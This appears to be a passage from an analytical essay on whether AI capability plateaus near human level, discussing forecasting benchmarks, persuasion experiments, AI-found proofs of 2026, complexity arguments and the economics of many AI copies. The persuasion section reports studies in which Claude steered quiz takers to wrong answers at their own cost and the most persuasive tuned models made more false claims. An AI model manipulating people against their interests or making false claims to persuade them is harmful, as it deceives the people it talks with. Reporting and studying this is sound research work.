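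The reader's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Cannell's account can explain either outcome by calling the world small when a machine wins and large when it loses. The same results fit the simpler idea that nearly every task can be done better than people do it, and that machines have so far managed this on only some. Cannell expects AI to surpass people in general as its computing power grows, so his point limits what games can prove but doesn't support a plateau.

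### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think chess is unusual because on many other tasks chance leaves little room to outperform trained people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, especially those who work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

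Forecasting has a standard measure that separates chance from error. A forecaster who gives an event a probability q gets a Brier score of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is p, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even for someone who knows the exact odds. The second is the forecaster's mistake. Suppose a party has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election and a forecaster says 60. Chance contributes 0.21 to the average score and the mistake only 0.01, so a perfect forecaster would score about 5 per cent better. But if bets were priced at the forecaster's odds, someone who knew the true odds could pay 60 cents for a bet worth 70 cents on average, for an expected profit of 17 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people are near the limit on accuracy, and the small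 improvement left could still be very valuable.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares people with models in ForecastBench, which asks about events that have yet to happen, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record) scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already passed the general public. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus.

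These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the best people were still ahead, but they don't show that those people were near the limit. A perfect forecaster would average a score of 0.081 on questions where one outcome has a 91% chance and the other 9%, but a mediocre forecaster might average the same score on much easier questions. We can't distinguish these cases from the score alone, because each event happens only once and its true probability can't be observed. To refute the prediction, a model would have to clearly beat superforecasters, not just match them.

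Neither human forecasters nor Claude expected AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as early as it did, in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another problem in its class would be solved by the end of the year. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecasts on Metaculus pointed to 2035, and in July they had pointed to the 2040s. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. It later said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

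Little of that error was due to chance, because the people working on the proof could have given a much better forecast. Irreducible error therefore depends on what the forecaster knows, and an AI that can read far more than a team of people might have less of it. Elections may be different, since much of what decides a close one happens after forecasters make their predictions.

Machines surpassed people long ago at predicting processes that a computer can model. No meteorologist working by hand could match a modern weather model, and in 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading conventional model on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Weather is chaotic, and forecasts of it have irreducible error too, but the limit on their accuracy turned out to be far beyond human ability.

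### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater who had no such facts. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

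Participants in that experiment lost nothing by changing their minds. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing persuasion against someone's interests. About 1,200 people took a quiz in which correct answers earned money, while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who would earn a bonus for succeeding. People went along with Claude about 68 per cent of the time and with human persuaders about 60 per cent. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers got more questions wrong and earned less.

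The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary volunteers, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 4,955 participants read political messages written by GPT-4 or by experts in persuasion. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues. In a later experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg's team found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions could make it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

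If training can still increase a model's persuasive effect by half, the models of 2025 were not at the limit of persuasion, and the experts whom an untuned GPT-4 could match probably weren't either. But these effects are only shifts of a few points in opinion or losses of a few pennies. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is a different task that may take a skilled con artist months, and a short conversation about tax policy is weak evidence about whether a model or the con artist would be better at it.

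### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical ability has no maximum, because however good a mathematician is, some theorems remain out of reach. No general formula can give the maximum length of proof that a theorem of a given length might need. If one existed, a computer could determine whether any statement has a proof by checking all proofs up to that length, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. In principle, then, there is no limit to how far mathematical ability could exceed that of the best people, and the practical question is whether a machine can surpass them.

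In May 2026, a language model for the first time settled a fairly well-known math problem, a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Language models settled much more famous problems over the next six months.

| Problem | Unsolved for | Who solved it | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 90 years | OpenAI, September | an internal system with about 10,000 agents |
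| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 years | OpenAI, October | part of a release in which most results came from a single prompt |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | about 17 years | Physical Superintelligence (PSI), November | an automated research system |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with Claude, November | months of guidance from an expert |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. OpenAI's system took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, also with AI, and published a stronger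 result in November.

Quantum computers' biggest advantages, such as in factoring large numbers, rely on a hidden pattern in the input. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) shows that without such a pattern, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. PSI found the proof with its own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model.

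The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread out. If it is true, a standard formula for counting the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge proved a more general version of the hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the next day the Lean community confirmed with several independent checkers that it is correct.

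Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he set the direction by proposing to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem and by finding the right setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested counting primes up to X by chaining together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, or about a million copies when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

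### Cheaper or greater intelligence

The proofs are examples of greater intelligence, and not just cheaper intelligence, only if no practical amount of human-level labour could have found them.

The amount of labour explains a lot of the Navier–Stokes result. If each of 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at a human pace, they did about 440 working years of mathematics. A large research programme could put in that many years of human work, but not in four days. The agents also started from everything people had already learned about the equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who has worked on the problem himself, wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof follows one of the expected paths. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an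 exact one lies nearby.

The Riemann proof also draws heavily on existing work. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), its argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem in the 1960s, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A learner with human ability might have found it if it knew the literature far better than any person does. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page attempt without AI, but readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

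But generations of the best mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, probably for far more than a few hundred person-years in total. In March, Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. Yudkowsky argues that this result also can't be explained by companies announcing whichever famous problems happened to suit AI, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the one to watch.

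Some of the ideas machines produce look new. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, roughly, for a large family of problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than known methods give is as hard as finding the exact one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her messages about it in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" built through a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists. Strangeness alone does not show deeper understanding, because a machine can find an odd construction by trying a great many.

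Running many copies of a weaker model, say one from 2025, on the same problems could help to show whether labour or ability explains the newer models' proofs. If enough copies found the same proofs, labour would explain them. If no affordable number of copies succeeded, the newer models would have an ability that more copies can't replace. Most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, which suggests ability because nobody had to steer many agents, although one prompt can set off a great deal of computation.

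The evidence is reasonably clear, though not conclusive, that AI now gets results the best people had failed to get on well-defined mathematical problems.

It is less clear whether that ability extends to other work. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on any task with a definite test, which includes much of the work of improving AI.

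### Whether people can follow the proofs

Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Someone writing 100 lines every working day would need nearly 700 years to write it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading that version at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

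In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gave mathematicians an answer but not yet a solution. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that also found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem holds, but it may not hold for the reason the written proof gives.

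An incomprehensible proof could be the work of a superior mind, but it could equally be the work of a clumsy one that added steps until the computer accepted them. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, perhaps immediately. If a 200-page version appears in 2027, people will be able to understand it, as Deutsch would predict, but they will still have needed a machine to find the proof. AI could keep discovering more even if what people can understand levels off.

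### The argument from computational complexity

Another argument for a plateau accepts that AI may become more intelligent but denies that this would achieve much. Naam made it in 2014, and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, has made a similar one. Branwen sets it out in steps, which in short are:

1. Most tasks that need intelligence become steeply harder as they get larger.
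2. Anyone, human or machine, can therefore solve only small cases.
3. The most intelligent agent solves cases only slightly larger than others can.
4. Slightly larger cases bring only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With one well-known exact method, each extra city roughly doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

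Naam applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design one only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70 per cent of its own level. Branwen replied that this can't be literally true, because the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor. A more sensible version of the argument is that each further gain takes more computation, but that produces a plateau only if the AI can't get more computers.

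The first step in the argument is the weakest. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but real tasks seldom require exact answers or involve the worst case. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities at most 0.05 per cent longer than the best possible. An agent can also change the task. For example, a robot that sees badly can follow lines its owner paints on the warehouse floor.

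The third step doesn't follow, because how fast a problem gets harder doesn't determine how good each solver is. People and machines face the same growth in difficulty, but one may work a million times faster or use better rules of thumb. Chess and Go get steeply harder as the board grows, yet machines play both far better than people do.

Some limits bind everyone, and AI proved two important ones in November 2026. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, has no short formula of a certain kind. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of steps needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows, far more than the proven minimum, so a faster method may exist.

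The other limit, on matrix multiplication, is known exactly. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered the exponent from 2.3713, the best that people had reached, to 2.25 in October, and proved the next month that no method can go lower. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true value was 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the best human method needed about three times as many steps as the limit, ignoring constant factors. The plateau argument predicts the same pattern for intelligence as a whole, with a ceiling that no mind can pass and people already fairly close to it. But matrix multiplication is only one well-defined task, and people had not closed the remaining gap before a machine did.

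### Small advantages that compound

Even if a more intelligent agent does only slightly better on each task, the last two steps of the complexity argument can fail. Branwen gives the example of Carlsen playing Komodo at chess. If Komodo wins 94 per cent of games and loses the rest, it wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, so Carlsen's chances fall from about one in 17 for a single game to one in 500 for a match. A much smaller edge also grows over longer matches. A player who wins 55 per cent of games has about an 84 per cent chance of winning a 101-game match and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a 1,001-game match.

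Investment returns also compound, so an investor who earns 7 per cent a year instead of 6 ends up with a third more money after 30 years. In a race or a bidding war, a tiny lead may be enough to win the whole prize.

Branwen also compares animal brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not obviously 11 times as intelligent, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Evolution was therefore already getting steeply diminishing returns from extra neurons before it produced the human brain, yet the last gains still let humans take over most of the planet.

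However, an advantage compounds only if it recurs many times and the mistakes are largely independent. If Komodo had a blind spot like KataGo's, an opponent who found it could win every game of the match. Rivals may also copy whatever the leader does well, as professional Go players did after 2016. A doctor who has no treatment for a disease gains little from diagnosing it slightly more accurately, however many patients the doctor sees.

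## What cheap human-level intelligence could do in large amounts

The first two premises of the plateau argument are that algorithms have a ceiling and that the brain is close to it. The third is that more chips and more copies would not make up for this, so AI could only get cheaper. Even if the first two are true, the price of work affects which problems people can practically solve. A proof that takes a million working years would cost $200 billion at $200,000 a year, which is out of reach. At $2,000 a year it would cost $2 billion, which a large company could pay. A big enough fall in price could therefore turn cheaper intelligence into greater intelligence, provided that many human-level workers together can solve problems that a few cannot.

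### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three possible forms of superhuman intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster than they are.

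A limit on how good algorithms can get does not rule out speed or collective superintelligence, because both could use an algorithm no better than the brain's. It makes quality superintelligence less likely, but a larger machine could still have abilities that an equally efficient smaller one lacks. Herculano-Houzel suggests that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. If so, the human brain is an example, because no chimpanzee could learn algebra, however long it tried.

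Even if AI leveled off near human level, a company could make many copies of a system as good as the best mathematicians. This matters because many ordinary people cannot always match one excellent person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Each copy of the AI would also start fully trained, while a new human researcher takes more than 20 years to raise and educate. For both reasons, the eight billion people already alive are a poor guide to what a million such copies could do.

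### A million chips

Nobody has published the cost of running an AI that can do everything a human worker can, so this example rests on assumptions:

- A company has a million AI chips, and each costs $2 an hour, including its purchase price.
- One human-level worker needs ten chips to think at human speed.
- The company can make a worker 50 times faster by giving it 50 times as many chips.
- The copies never stop. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and a year has 8,760, so each copy at human speed does 4.38 working years in a calendar year.

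The outer columns show what happens if the AI is ten times less or ten times more efficient.

| | Ten times less efficient | Main example | Ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per worker at human speed | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of an hour's work | $200 | $20 | $2 |
| Workers at human speed | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Or workers at 50 times human speed | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
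| Working years done in a calendar year | 43,800 | 438,000 | 4.38 million |
| Cost of a working year | $400,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |

The company spends about $17.5 billion a year in every column. In the main example, this buys as much working time as 438,000 people would provide, equal to about 5 per cent of the 8.9 million full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. Even the last column could still be possible with a ceiling at the brain's level. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about what one top-end chip of 2023 could do, so a worker that needed only one such chip would roughly match the brain's efficiency without exceeding it.

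If algorithms stopped improving, the workforce would still grow with the number of chips. Doubling the chips every year would turn 100,000 workers into 3.2 million in five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so it takes more than 14 years to double.

Extra copies and extra speed suit different problems. The 2,000 fast workers do as much total work as 100,000 at human speed, but each fast worker does 219 working years of continuous thinking in a calendar year. Andrew Wiles spent about eight years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, including one year repairing a gap. A fast worker with his ability could do that much thinking in about two weeks. A worker at human speed would need nearly two years, and adding more of them would not help if each step depended on the one before. The assumed speed is optimistic,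 though, because chips that run a single worker together lose time passing data to each other.

### Formalising two enormous proofs

The best evidence on what copies and speed can achieve comes from formalisation, which means rewriting existing proofs in Lean. In August 2026, Claude formalised a version of Wiles's proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 6,300 tokens a second. If there were 50 agents, each produced about 126 tokens a second, nearly 40 times as fast as a person talking at 150 words a minute. This makes a 50-fold speed-up seem plausible, although output speed is not the same as thinking speed.

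The agents needed very little direction. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, and their other input was encouragement and occasional comments on priorities. The agents often finished sooner than they had forecast. One step they expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes. But they were following a published account of Wiles's argument, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. They also used Prove2Me, a platform researchers had designed for dividing up this kind of work.

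Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a larger job with more human involvement. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. If all 31 had worked every day of the run, they would have put in a combined total of about three working years, not counting preparation.

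Neither project tested whether AI workers can choose a good problem or find a route to an answer that nobody knows. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says that Claude's result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Lean also checks immediately whether an agent's step is valid, while a manager or a doctor seldom gets feedback that quick or reliable.

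The work required more than transcription. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In the most serious case, the team found a problem in a published argument and took a different approach. The project also produced a new result in group theory.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hard for mathematicians to reuse because it proves several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs. Work by agents does not seem to be inherently hard to reuse, though. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how the company turned a 7,500-page reference work on geometry into a library that other proofs can build on.

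### Why ten times the workers do less than ten times the work

Ord uses a growth equation in which the number of researchers is raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.7, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 25 times as fast.

The Fermat project shows one source of the loss. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts failed because the agents lost track of which theorems depended on which, and duplicated one another's work. Even in the successful run, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. This much waste would be prohibitively expensive with human experts, but it matters less when another worker costs $20 an hour.

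Workers also have to wait for one another. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a system, built by a team at Tsinghua and Warwick universities, that formalised four major theorems from the classification in about seven months. Fifteen people had already formalised one of the four, which took them six years. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast. The proof of its final theorem was a network of 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458 links. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, no number of workers could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one (30,298 ÷ 458).

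Prove2Me avoids this limit by letting agents assume an intermediate theorem and prove later results from it before anyone has proved the theorem itself. When agents proved the last missing statement for Fermat's Last Theorem, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds. This works in mathematics because people can state an intermediate theorem exactly before proving it, which researchers usually can't do with the result of an experiment.

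Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, in which case a thousand reviewers would catch few more errors than one. The Fermat run is mildly reassuring about this. On its last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only reasoned about.

### When physical work is the limit

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu make the strongest general case that quantity saturates. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work, such as surgery and construction, and intelligence work, which anyone could do remotely. They combine the two in this equation:

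Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is economic output, P is the amount of physical work and I is the amount of intelligence work. The weight τ reflects how important physical work is, and ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, each has limited value without the other, and output levels off when only I increases. In their main example, τ is 0.2 and ρ is about −2/3. They also try a ρ of 0.25, which makes replacement much easier. If P stays at 1, output changes as follows:

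| Intelligence work | Output with ρ = −2/3 | Output with ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | unlimited |

In the middle column, the first tenfold increase in intelligence work more than quadruples output, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about a fifth. Even so, the maximum is an 11-fold increase in output, which would take an economy growing by 2 per cent a year more than 120 years to reach.

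The limit also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu took their main value of ρ from studies of how machines and labour replace each other in manufacturing, and chose τ for illustration. They also tried values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. With τ at 0.2, the maximum output is 5 when ρ is −1 and almost ten million when ρ is −0.1, so the equation allows either a low limit or one too high to matter.

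The evidence cited to show that returns are already levelling off is fairly weak. In a Danish study, chatbots saved workers about 3 per cent of their time, but those chatbots were far less capable than today's agents. A famous study of gifted children also rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. This shows that IQ is an imperfect guide to achievement among people, who all have human-sized brains, but it is little help in predicting what a workforce of millions of tireless AI experts could do.

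Physical limits still constrain what intelligence can achieve. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball player who could not hit every ball even with an infinitely intelligent brain, because some balls are out of reach. It also reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build. Drug trials are also slow. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including eight years of trials, infinitely fast thinkers would save only two years. They might save more by choosing better drugs to test, since about nine in ten that enter human trials fail.

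A reader of Kording and Marinescu's article objected that AI could design robots and the factories to make them, so physical work would not stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu expect this to happen slowly, because the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. But slow growth would not put a ceiling on physical work. If robots could double the number of robot factories every 25.6 months, there would be about 1,000 times as many after 21 years.

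Physical limits of this kind would equally constrain a mind with a far better algorithm, so they do not support the claim that the brain is near-optimal. They also constrain some fields much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology will speed up most, and that drug development and particle physics will lag behind.

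### What a notebook cannot do

Chollet plays down the advantages of machines for a different reason. He argues that people can already get most of a machine's speed and memory from external tools. This is true of storage and arithmetic but less true of speed, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and interpret the result. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 29,500 theorems in Claude's proof would need about two and a half working years just to read them.

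Notes also don't let a person consider more things at once, as Towell objected. His 500 variables form about 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven, so examining every group at one per second would take 47 million years.

Tools help people apply a known rule far more than they help people discover one. Suppose 500 switches are each on or off at random, and an alarm sounds whenever an odd number are on. Anyone who knows this can predict the alarm by tallying the switches on paper. But knowing the positions of seven switches, or even 499, doesn't help predict the alarm, so a person who studied the switches in small groups would probably never discover the rule. Seeing all 500 at once might not be enough either, because rules like this are also very hard for neural networks to learn.

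GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are a more direct test, though on a machine. Astra did much worse when it had to rely on its written notes than when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next. But machines do not have the unlimited memory that Chollet attributes to them. Claude's agents succeeded with Fermat's Last Theorem only after they had a shared map of the theorems, which served much like a notebook.

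Towell's best real example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had worked on this for decades with notebooks, databases and supercomputers. He argues that they failed because thousands of parts of a protein affect one another at the same time, and AlphaFold can consider them all together. AlphaFold still depended on physical work, since it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had measured in laboratories.

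Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is an external tool, and that biologists who use it can now predict protein shapes. If AI counts as a tool, people with tools will always be able to do whatever AI can do for them. But then his argument no longer shows that machines will have little advantage over people, because the tool does the part of the thinking that people could not.
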